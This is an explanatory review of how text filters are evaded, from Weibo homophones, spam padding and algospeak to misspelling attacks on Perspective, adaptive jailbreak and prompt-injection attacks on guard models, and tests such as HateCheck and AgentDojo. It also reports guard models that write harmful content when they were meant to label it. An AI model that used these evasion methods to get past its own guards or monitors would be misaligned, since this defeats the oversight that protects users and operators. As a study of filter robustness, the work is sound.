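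That threefold difference covers only the 177 disguised and 31 undisguised posts that vanished while the accounts behind them were still active. Most of the other undisguised posts that disappeared did so because Weibo blocked or froze the account. The test was also lenient, since the accounts had no followers and many of the topics were old. The overall result still fits earlier findings that Chinese censorship starts with keyword matching, followed by review by large numbers of human censors. The disguised posts got past the keyword filter, but the human censors could still understand them.

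Other people could also read the disguised posts. The researchers showed them to 22 native speakers, who were told that some words had been replaced, and readers reported difficulty in only 3% of 1,824 readings. Yet they recovered all the original words in only 30% of readings, and at least half of them in 60%. Many people evidently got the gist from context without working out the code. Fillies and colleagues measured a greater loss of understanding with language models, though they asked their models to restore the whole statement.

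If censors listed every homophone, they would also block innocent posts, because people use the same strings of characters in ordinary writing. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues counted how often the strings occurred in 11.7 million ordinary posts and scaled the result up to Weibo's 100 million posts a day. They estimated 47,000 false alarms a day for each censored keyword. For the 422 keywords in their data, this comes to nearly 20 million posts, a fifth of the platform's traffic, if no post matches more than one keyword. Checking the matches by hand, at 50 posts a minute, would take more than 15 hours of work per keyword per day. These estimates apply to a filter that looks only at the characters. A filter that could use the rest of the post to tell a real river crab from a complaint about censorship could block only the complaint, without anyone having to check every match.

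### Padding against the first statistical filters

Email providers were early to try filters that weigh the whole message. The spam filters of the early 2000s learned from messages that people had marked as spam or legitimate. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds the weights up:

score = log [*P*(spam) / *P*(legitimate)] + the sum, over all words in the message, of log [*P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate)]

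*P*(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and *P*(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The filter blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. It works well on a misspelling that has appeared often enough in its training mail. Legitimate mail almost never contains "V1agra", so the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

Adding up the weights also created a weakness that keyword lists don't have. A listed word triggers a list no matter how much harmless text surrounds it, but in a sum, words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights, and enough of them can cancel out the suspicious ones. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested this kind of padding on two filters they had trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was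 a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but is trained to choose the ones that best separate spam from legitimate mail. Both had a false-positive rate of 10%, partly because users had mislabelled some messages.

Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because spammers already used them so much that they had become a sign of spam. Better-chosen words worked. Without feedback from the filter, a spammer needed 112 extra words to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter and 149 to get it past a maximum entropy filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed far fewer. After 3,000 to 4,000 tests, 59 words were enough for naive Bayes and 20 for maximum entropy. After 60,000 to 70,000 tests, 29 and 9 were enough, respectively. Lowd and Meek thought that even 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for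 someone planning to send 10 million.

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate, but it was easier to beat once the spammer had feedback. Its accuracy came partly from large weights on a few words, which a spammer could find and exploit. When Lowd and Meek forced the weights to be smaller, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, though still fewer than against naive Bayes.

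Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Padding had cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. After padded messages were added to the training data, both filters again blocked about as much spam as before, padded or not. However, the new test drew its padding from the same word lists as the retraining, so it shows only that retraining works against padding the operator has already seen. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers find new words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006), a review of experiments on adding words to spam, describes a drawback of retraining on such messages, which made one filter more likely to treat legitimate mail as spam.

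A statistical filter therefore also lags behind usage. It can learn a new misspelling or coded word without anyone adding it to a list, but it needs examples first.

### Algospeak

Coded vocabulary has since become common on social media, where it is called "algospeak". *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a BBC article in The Star, describes people writing "unalived" for "killed", "seggs" for "sex" and "pew pews" for "guns". Some substitutes change a consonant, some rhyme with the original, and others only share its rhythm. PBS's *Is social media censorship unaliving language* gives the example of "panini" for "pandemic". A moderator could easily add "unalived" to a keyword list, but adding "panini" would also block posts about sandwiches.

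Outsiders can't easily tell whether the big platforms still have such lists. A YouTube spokesperson told the BBC that YouTube has no list of banned words. TikTok publishes none, so its users guess and pass on what they have heard. Linguists interviewed by the University of Illinois in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) point out that companies make moderation decisions internally. TikTok masks swear words in its automatic captions but leaves them audible, according to Babbel's *How Censorship Is Creating A New TikTok Language*. That suggests a list, although a classifier could do the same. Sightengine, which sells moderation software, still recommends lists for narrow jobs such as spotting mentions of a competitor, because they are quick to set up and change.

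YouTube's denial also doesn't rule out penalties for the word "killed". Without any keyword list, a classifier could learn which words tend to accompany violence and penalise them. A creator whose views drop after using the word could not tell a list from a classifier, and would have reason to avoid the word either way.

The best recent measurement of how often people alter words to avoid moderation comes from China, where platform moderation overlaps with state censorship. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) collected 200,913 videos that retell film plots from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Software extracted the captions, a language model picked out words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, and Zhao checked the results by hand, producing a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. Around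 80% of the creators altered words, especially words about violence and crime. The count leaves out emojis and substitute words, so the true extent is greater. But Zhao chose film summaries because they are full of violence and sex, so other kinds of video probably contain fewer altered words.

Creators also disguised words such as "first" and "most". Chinese law bans absolute claims in advertising, so commercial tools that check scripts for sensitive terms flag such words. Videos with a built-in paid advertisement contained fewer altered words overall, but more on the few topics that creators had been explicitly warned about. This surprised Zhao, who had expected money to make creators more careful on every topic. Perhaps creators with clear instructions can stop guessing about everything else.

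Zhao concludes that people's beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than the moderation itself, and that distrust keeps them altering words whatever assurances the platform gives. If so, the spread of algospeak is poor evidence that it works. A creator who writes "seggs" and keeps the video online doesn't know whether it would also have stayed up with "sex". The Weibo researchers could tell only because they posted both versions.

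Coded spellings are a bigger drawback for people trying to reach strangers than for closed groups, where learning the code can be part of belonging. A sex educator wants strangers to find her, and they search for the ordinary word. One company's reel began "Did you know sx isn't supposed to hurt?", and QOSHE's *Sex Educators Are Self-Censoring Online to Avoid Content Bans. Does it Work?* (2026) notes that this looks like a typing error at first glance. Some educators accept the drawback because the filter has already punished them for harmless material. An educator named Plumb, interviewed for *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, began altering words after repeated flags led to the loss of her TikTok account. The codes that reach the most people are also the easiest for a platform to learn, and moderators already know a word like "unalived" by the time a newspaper explains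 it to readers.

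## Whether toxicity classifiers stopped the misspellings that beat keyword lists

A toxicity classifier learns from comments people have written, including misspelled ones, so in principle nobody has to list the variants of an insult. But in 2017, adding a single letter could hide an insult from the classifier Perspective. The published examples soon became less effective, and by the end of 2020 Perspective detected about three quarters of the altered spellings in a test designed to find its weak points.

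### Why one changed letter can hide a word

To build Perspective, Jigsaw and Google took millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate each from "very toxic" to "very healthy", according to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). The model learned which features of a comment went with which ratings. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but raters could mark a comment as toxic for either reason.

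Outsiders could only partly reconstruct the model. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) describes classifiers that treat a comment as an unordered collection of words. *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) describes a neural network that looks up a stored list of numbers for each word. The second paper appeared online in 2025, but it began as a class project and cites web pages as they stood in 2019. Both descriptions could be right, since Jigsaw updated the model over the years without announcing every change.

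A model that reads whole words has a fixed vocabulary. In training, it learns how strongly each of those words goes with high ratings, and it typically replaces every other word with a single "unknown" entry. If "idiot" is in the vocabulary and "idiiot" isn't, the model gets the same input from "idiiot" as from a rare surname. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) describes a hate speech detector that had linked the unknown entry with harmless text. When tested on offensive tweets from another collection, it classed 89% of them as not hateful, apparently because its vocabulary was small. On average, more than 40% of the words in each tweet were unknown to it. Perspective may have worked in a similar way in 2017, because Hosseini and colleagues found that it gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34%.

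Many newer language models split text into word pieces. A common word is usually one piece, but a misspelling such as "idiiot" may break into "id", "ii" and "ot", which rarely appeared in insults in the training data. These pieces are a weaker sign of toxicity than the whole word, though some of the signal may remain if the training data contained similar misspellings.

A model that reads characters loses less information when a word is misspelled than one that reads whole words. "Idiot" contains three runs of three letters, "idi", "dio" and "iot". The misspelling "idiiot" still contains "idi" and "iot", so a model that has learned to associate all three runs with insults can still use two of them.

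Gröndahl and colleagues found that adding a common swear word to friendly sentences raised Perspective's score from 0.02 to 0.77 for "I love you" and from 0.03 to 0.82 for "You are great". When a score depends this heavily on one word, it can also drop by most of its value if somebody disguises that word.

### Attacks on Perspective and other classifiers

Hosseini and colleagues took nine rude comments about climate change, Brexit and the US election from Perspective's demonstration website. They misspelled the abusive words or broke them up with dots or spaces, and the comments' toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" cut one comment's score from 84% to 20%. An alteration that hid a word in one comment also hid it in others, so an attacker could collect working misspellings in a dictionary.

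The researchers demonstrated this on nine comments and picked the alterations that worked. They also reported that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings of toxic words. Their result therefore shows that someone who could see the scores and keep trying would find an alteration that got past the classifier, but not how often an ordinary misspelling would succeed.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, used a less selective sample of 136 toxic comments drawn at random. They trained software to alter letters to fool their own classifier, then submitted the altered comments to Perspective. The average Perspective score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments (plus or minus about eight percentage points) fell below 0.7, the cutoff for "toxic". Some of those were still rated "uncertain" (0.3 to 0.7), and a cautious site might send them to a moderator.

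The software never adjusted its alterations in response to Perspective's scores, so an attacker who did could probably have done better. Human raters still judged 87.6% of the altered toxic sentences to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of the unaltered ones, although the researchers checked this on sentences from a slightly different version of the software.

Gröndahl and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from four earlier papers, five that read words and two that read characters. They then altered the hateful texts in each detector's test set in six ways, two that changed letters, two that changed the spaces between or inside words, and two that added unrelated words at the end. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts that a detector catches (*r*) with the share of its flags that are correct (*p*):

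F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches nothing scores 0. The table shows the scores of one detector of each kind, before and after the researchers added altered texts to its training data. On unaltered text, the word-based detector scored 0.70 and the character-based one 0.75.

| Alteration | Word-based, attacked | Word-based, retrained | Character-based, attacked | Character-based, retrained |
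|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Digits for letters | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spaces between words removed | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Words typical of harmless texts added | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Removing the spaces turned the whole comment into one unknown word for the word-based detectors, and the scores of all five fell to about zero. Neither character-based detector collapsed under any of the six attacks, but the contrast isn't entirely due to whether the detectors read words or characters. Both character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, while all the word-based ones were trained on tweets, which averaged about 20.

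Adding harmless words weakened both kinds of detector, as it had weakened the spam filters that Lowd and Meek tested. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to a general weakness of classifiers that weigh all the evidence in a text. A hateful sentence makes a comment hateful whatever harmless words surround it, but in such a classifier the harmless words can outweigh the hateful ones.

### Repairing the text, the training data and the model

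Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano cleaned up the text before it reached Perspective, without changing Perspective itself. Their program searched each comment for disguised versions of listed toxic terms, allowing for look-alike symbols, stray punctuation and repeated letters, and restored the normal spelling. They tested it on 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website, using 1,000 mildly disguised and 1,000 more heavily disguised variants of each.

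Without the clean-up, the average score of the disguised variants fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the milder level of disguise and for 22 at the heavier one. With it, the average came within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the milder level and 20 at the heavier one. The largest remaining gap was 0.26. The clean-up roughly doubled processing time.

The test favoured the clean-up method because the researchers made the disguised variants with a scheme from the earlier paper that had introduced the method, and took the list of toxic terms from the same 24 comments. They left swapped letters, which Hosseini and colleagues had used to turn "stupid" into "stuipd", to future work. All the disguised comments were toxic, so the experiment could not measure how often the program would turn a harmless word into an insult. The method also needs a keyword list, which someone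 has to supply and update as new terms appear.

Retraining on altered text needs no such list, and in Gröndahl and colleagues' experiment it restored most of the performance lost to the attacks. Digits substituted for letters were easiest to handle, because the same digit always replaced the same letter and the detector could learn the altered spellings as new words. Swapped letters were harder, since a long word allows many different swaps. Retraining did not help the word-based detectors at all when spaces were removed, because each comment became one long word, which would be useful to the detector only if somebody posted exactly the same comment again.

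Hosseini and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word. Retraining also has the same limit here as in Lowd and Meek's work on spam. Gröndahl and colleagues used the same programs to generate the altered training texts and the attacks, so the good results apply to alterations the developer has anticipated.

Using an ordinary spell-checker takes less effort than retraining. It raised the word-based detector in the table from 0.40 to 0.67 against swapped letters, slightly more than retraining did, but it raised another word-based detector only from 0.23 to 0.43. Hosseini and colleagues warned that spell-checking could increase false alarms, presumably because it may change an unusual harmless word into an offensive one.

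Jigsaw eventually changed its model to read text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of using a fixed vocabulary of words or word pieces. A misspelling therefore cannot become an "unknown" word. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes this single model for many languages, which was trained on 38 million records and covers 18 languages, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Lees and colleagues report that it beat strong competing models on several tests, including one of disguised spellings that people can still read, and that Jigsaw put it into service.

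This fits what Gröndahl and colleagues had found about character-based detectors, but the evidence that it worked comes from the developers. The attacks described above all came before the new model, so they don't show how well it resisted an attacker who could study its scores.

### How much of the gap closed

Researchers have rarely tried the same attack on successive versions of a live filter, but several did so with the nine comments from 2017. Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted Hosseini's altered versions in 2018. The score for the comment with "idiiot" rose from 0.20 to 0.94, and the scores for the other eight rose from 0.02–0.17 to 0.38–0.90.

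Even after the repair, a site that used the Coral Project's default threshold of 0.8 would have rejected all nine original comments but accepted six of the altered ones. Gröndahl and colleagues then changed the word boundaries and added one friendly word to each comment, which brought all nine scores below 0.40. Perspective labelled comments under that level as unlikely to be considered toxic.

Kahu and Ahuja also tried the 2017 alterations, in about 2019, and reported that the attack was now "futile" because Perspective gave the altered text high scores. They then found other alterations that worked, without much difficulty. They altered 20,705 tweets from a hate speech collection in seven ways and counted how many fell below a toxicity score of 0.66. Typing errors in the most toxic words moved 31.2% of the tweets below that score, and changes to the spaces between words moved nearly 80%.

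Their highest figure, 86.8%, came from combining two alterations, but it includes about 7% of tweets for which Perspective returned no score. Whether such a tweet evades the filter depends on what the site does with unscored text. Only classmates at a presentation checked whether the altered tweets were still readable, and they unanimously agreed that the examples were. The researchers also tested HateSonar, a simple statistical model trained on a 2017 dataset, so their results don't show how later detectors would perform.

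*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence of Perspective's trouble with misspellings shortly before the character-level model was introduced. It uses short test statements that each test one ability, and five people checked every label. In December 2020 the researchers ran the statements through Perspective, using its score for attacks on someone's identity and a threshold of 0.5. They also tested two versions of BERT, a language model that reads word pieces, after training them further on labelled tweets. The table shows the share of hateful statements that each model recognised.

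| Hateful statements | Perspective | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly spelled, strong dislike | 98.6% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 88.7% | 69.9% | 58.6% |
| Letters missing | 74.3% | 59.3% | 47.9% |
| Spaces between words missing | 80.1% | 68.1% | 51.1% |
| Spaces added inside words | 74.0% | 43.9% | 37.6% |
| Digits for letters | 68.2% | 48.0% | 43.9% |

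Perspective missed 2 of the 140 plainly spelled statements and about 179 of the 760 altered ones, or 24%. Differences in content may explain some of that gap, since the altered statements were not all respellings of the plain ones. The BERT model trained on four times as many tweets did worse on every kind of altered spelling, although the two sets of training tweets also used different labels.

Missing 24% of the altered statements is far better than missing nine out of nine, but the improvement is smaller than these numbers suggest because Hosseini and colleagues chose alterations that worked, while Röttger and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. The 24% is also the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about three-quarters of the time.

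Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The test set is also fixed, so it does not reflect later changes in how people write.

General-purpose language models later did better on similar tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the statements to ten more languages and adapted the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) ran tests of this kind on ChatGPT, which recognised more than 90% of the hateful statements with missing spaces, added spaces or digits for letters in nearly every language, and never fewer than 83%. The English statements had been public since 2020, so they may have been in ChatGPT's training data, but the results held up in the other languages. Keyword lists had struggled with these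 same alterations, so this is good evidence that learned models can generalise across them, at least when nobody is adjusting the spelling to fool the model.

Both systems often flagged harmless text that resembled hate. In the 2020 test, Perspective correctly passed only 15.6% of statements that quoted hateful remarks to condemn them, and 3.8% of statements that negated hate, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Hosseini and colleagues found the same fault in 2017, when they inserted "not" into their nine comments and every score stayed at 65% or higher. ChatGPT correctly passed between 1.4% and 41% of the condemning quotations, depending on the language. These statements are deliberately difficult, so the figures don't give a false-positive rate for everyday comments. They do show that the systems got better at recognizing disguised insults without getting much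 better at judging how people use them.

Reading characters also doesn't help with code made of ordinary words. The model can connect "idiiot" with "idiot" because they share most of their letters, but the spelling of "pew pews" doesn't connect it with "guns". The model needs examples of the new usage or enough context to guess it. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) used a new benchmark to test the updated Perspective on toxic language that earlier tests had overlooked. They found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective systematically missed hate that depends on background knowledge, and that it scored only the opening part of a long text, which its documentation didn't mention.

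Altered spelling became a much less reliable way past these classifiers, and the 2017 examples stopped working fairly quickly. But until at least 2020, someone who knew that one alteration had failed could often succeed with a similar one. The 2022 model may have been harder to evade this way, but researchers would have needed to attack it as persistently as its predecessors to find out.

### The end of the Perspective service

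There is little time left to do so, because Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for larger quotas in February and will not help customers move to another service. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced, there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and its own mission has changed.

Even while Perspective was running, results from different years were hard to compare because Jigsaw did not let researchers choose the model version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A changed score for a misspelled comment could therefore reflect a fix for misspellings, a general shift in the scores, or both. The nine comments are easier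 to interpret because Gröndahl and colleagues rescored the originals along with the altered versions. Eight of the originals had risen by 6 to 16 percentage points and the ninth had fallen by one, while the altered versions had risen by 36 to 74.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to study how the model rated the comments in those datasets, but they won't be able to submit a new misspelling and see its score.

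## Whether guard models hold against attackers who adapt

Guard models are built from general language models trained on a vast range of text, which should help them catch paraphrases and coded words missing from the training data of a toxicity classifier like Perspective. The better guard models stop most attempts that use published attacks. But in the 2025 tests that let attackers adjust their text to the filter, the attackers usually got through.

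### What a guard model reads, and when

Meta publishes two guard models that do different jobs. Llama Guard 4 judges whether text or images are harmful. According to the *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, it has 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Meta made it by pruning a general model, Llama 4 Scout, and fine-tuning the result. Its categories of unsafe content follow a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*.

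*AprielGuard* (2025), which compares a new guard model with existing ones, describes Llama Prompt Guard 2 as a lightweight classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. It has 86 million parameters, and Llama Guard 4 has about 140 times as many. Prompt Guard doesn't check for harmful subjects, so it may pass a plain request for a bomb recipe. Llama Guard may not flag an instruction hidden in a web page that tells an AI agent to forward someone's email, because the text itself may not fall under anything the model classifies as harmful.

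Google's ShieldGemma, which has 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, judges both prompts and answers against defined safety policies. Unlike Llama Guard, it gives the operator a threshold to adjust.

An operator can run a guard on the prompt, the answer or both. A guard on the prompt can block a request before the protected model runs, but it has to predict from the request alone what the answer would contain. A guard on the answer checks what the model actually wrote, but usually has to wait for the model to finish. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested several guards both ways and found that each one always caused more delay when run on the answer than on the prompt. Most added no more than half a second.

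They also measured how often nine published attacks drew a harmful answer from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. GPT-4o graded the answers, and only those with the top score for harm and detail counted. One of the nine is an automated attack that spreads its request over a conversation and adapts as it goes. The table shows its results next to the average of the published rates for the other eight.

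| Guard | Harmful answers, average of eight attacks | Harmful answers, adaptive attack over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 91% |
| Llama Guard (first version), on prompts | 14% | 91% |
| Llama Guard (first version), on answers | 13% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard (first version), on prompts | 7% | 91% |
| WildGuard, on prompts | 4% | 96% |
| WildGuard, on answers | 6% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 4% | 92% |
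| GuardReasoner, on answers | 4% | 95% |

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it judges, blocked most of the attempts that got past Llama 3's own refusal training. The first Llama Guard made little difference. When it checked prompts, it let through 70% of all attempts, and most refusals came from the protected model itself. Each guard performed similarly whether it checked prompts or answers.

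None of the guards in the table helped against the adaptive attack. The rates above 91% don't show that a guard made things worse, because the attack ran afresh each time and each rate comes from only 100 requests. Of all the filters in the study, only GradientCuff, which examines the protected model's internal response to a prompt, cut the rate substantially, to 64%. It also had the highest false-positive rate on ordinary questions, at 8.3%. The protected model, Llama 3 8B, was very vulnerable to this attack, so one that refuses more reliably would probably have lowered all of these rates.

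### Guards that read a written policy

Most guard models learn one developer's categories during training. OpenAI released an alternative in October 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how these models read the operator's written policy each time they judge a text and reason about how it applies, so an operator can change the rules by editing a document. OpenAI supplies no default policy, so independent test results depend partly on the tester's own wording. *AprielGuard*, for example, had to supply its own policy to compare the smaller version with other guards.

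OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy on texts judged under several policies at once, where a text counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model. Scoring each policy separately would give higher figures. With ten policies, for example, a model that got each one right 93% of the time, independently, would score only 48% under the stricter rule.

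OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than a model that reasons from a policy. Reasoning also takes too much time and computation to use on everything posted to a large platform. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which texts Safety Reasoner will read, and sometimes lets Safety Reasoner finish checking after the user has received an answer.

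The same report includes jailbreak results, but for the models used as chatbots, not as filters. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and checked whether the models gave unsafe answers. The larger model avoided unsafe answers in 98% to 99% of cases and the smaller one in 92% to 96%, a little less often than the general model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI advises against using the models as chatbots, and tested them this way only because people who download them might do so anyway.

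Another of its tests comes closer to a filter's situation, because a guard has to read attackers' text, which may include instructions meant for the guard. OpenAI gave each model a standing instruction not to say a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met, then tried to make the model say it with a user message. The larger safeguard model kept to its instruction in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general models they came from.

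OpenAI treats this as less important for models that companies will use internally. But the result seems more relevant to filtering than that, because the same conflict arises when a developer puts the policy in the standing instructions and the suspect text in the user message. The test does not show how often such text would change a safety label.

### Disguised text that the guard misreads

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) expect most operators to choose a guard smaller than the model it protects, to reduce delay and cost. A smaller model has usually learned less about rare languages, codes and unusual formats. If an attacker disguises a request in a form the protected model can read but the guard cannot, the guard finds nothing harmful and lets it through, and the protected model may answer.

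In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) argue that altered text remains dangerous after it has fooled a guard because, unlike a disguised insult on a comment site, it doesn't have to be readable to people.

Wang and colleagues tested guard models on 315 harmful requests in Bengali. When screening prompts, Llama Guard let through 95% of the requests, WildGuard 80%, Prompt Guard all of them and GuardReasoner 35%. But Llama 3 gave a harmful answer to only 4.4% of the requests even with no guard in place. It may have refused the rest, or its Bengali may have been too weak for a useful answer. A more capable model would understand more of the requests, so preventing harmful answers would depend more on its refusals or on a guard that reads Bengali.

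An operator could block everything the guard can't read, but this would also block people who write in less common languages and programmers who paste in unusual data. Checking the answer works better than checking the prompt when a disguised question leads to a plain answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests with disguised requests, GuardReasoner let through 8 harmful answers out of 100 when it checked prompts and 3 when it checked answers. But the answer may also be disguised, so Anthropic redesigned its constitutional classifiers to read the prompt and answer together.

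A guard model as large as the model it protects would misread fewer texts. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which texts a larger model checks, which gets some of this benefit with less computation. But if a small classifier misses a disguised text, the larger model may never check it.

### Old character tricks and unfamiliar prompts

Hackett and colleagues tested six systems that detect jailbreaks or prompt injections: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, a commercial service that returns only a verdict, and five open models, one each from Meta, Nvidia and Vijil and two versions from Protect AI. The researchers altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks using twelve character tricks, similar to those that beat keyword lists, and eight existing programs that search for small changes in wording or spelling that alter a classifier's verdict. The table gives the average share of altered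 texts that each system labelled harmless.

| System | Character tricks, prompt injections | Character tricks, jailbreaks | Machine-found changes, prompt injections | Machine-found changes, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88% | 92% | 15% | 36% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 51% | 95% | 24% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 60% | 63% | 13% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 73% | 3% | 13% |
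| Nvidia NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | – | 73% | – | 65% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | – | 68% | – |

No system did well on every measure. Meta's Prompt Guard was the most robust to machine-found changes but missed most of the character tricks. Protect AI's second version, released five months after the first, missed far fewer character tricks but still missed about two thirds of the machine-found changes. Studying an open guard first raised attackers' success rate against Azure's closed one by about six percentage points on prompt injections and less than two on jailbreaks.

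These figures look worse than Perspective's in December 2020, when it missed 24% of the altered statements in the HateCheck test. The tests are not equivalent, because HateCheck used misspellings that people can easily read, while some of the twelve tricks produce text that few people would recognise. The rates also include any texts that the guard would have missed without alteration, and they don't show how often the protected model obeyed.

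Four of the five researchers work for Mindgard, an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. They told the suppliers about the techniques between February 2024 and April 2025, so some of the systems may have improved since.

Guards can also fail on plainly written requests if the attacker presents them in an unfamiliar way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models, including versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. The guards correctly judged 54% to 91% of the public prompts, but only 3% to 50% of the new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the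 new ones.

Young suspects that the guards had seen some of the public prompts in training, but the new prompts were also of a different kind and may have been harder. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop in score from public to new prompts, 6.5 points, which Young counts as the best generalisation. But no guard scored above 50% on the new prompts, so Granite can't have scored above about 57% on the public ones, and its drop was small mainly because it did poorly on both.

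The Llama Guard models caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of the harmless ones. The choice of test prompts may partly explain the low detection rate. About three quarters of the harmful prompts came from collections of jailbreaks, and Llama Guard classifies prompts by whether their subject is harmful, not by whether they contain a trick.

Young also found that Granite Guardian 3.2 and an Nvidia guard sometimes responded to a prompt by writing harmful content instead of labelling the prompt. Unlike a keyword list, a guard model can fail this way because it starts as a language model that answers requests, and training it to classify prompts doesn't entirely remove that behaviour.

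### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues chose and adapted an attack for each of twelve published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

Eight of the twelve defences were not filters. Three of these added instructions to the protected model's prompt, such as repeating the user's request after any outside text. Two of the three were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated email, chat and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in the material it reads. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third was tested on jailbreaks and failed against 98% of adaptive attacks.

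Three other defences trained the protected model on examples of attacks. Attacks on one of them, Meta SecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time according to its developers, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time.

Two more defences depended on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost nothing, but the attack redirected the protected model about as well as it would have with no defence. MELON stopped only 24% of attacks when the adversary knew nothing about it, and 5% when the adversary knew how it worked.

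The four filters were Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers built on BERT, the language model also used in HateCheck, and Model Armor is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues tested the filters only on prompt injection, with 80 AgentDojo cases. An automated search could try up to 800 texts per case, and received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the filter running.

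| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
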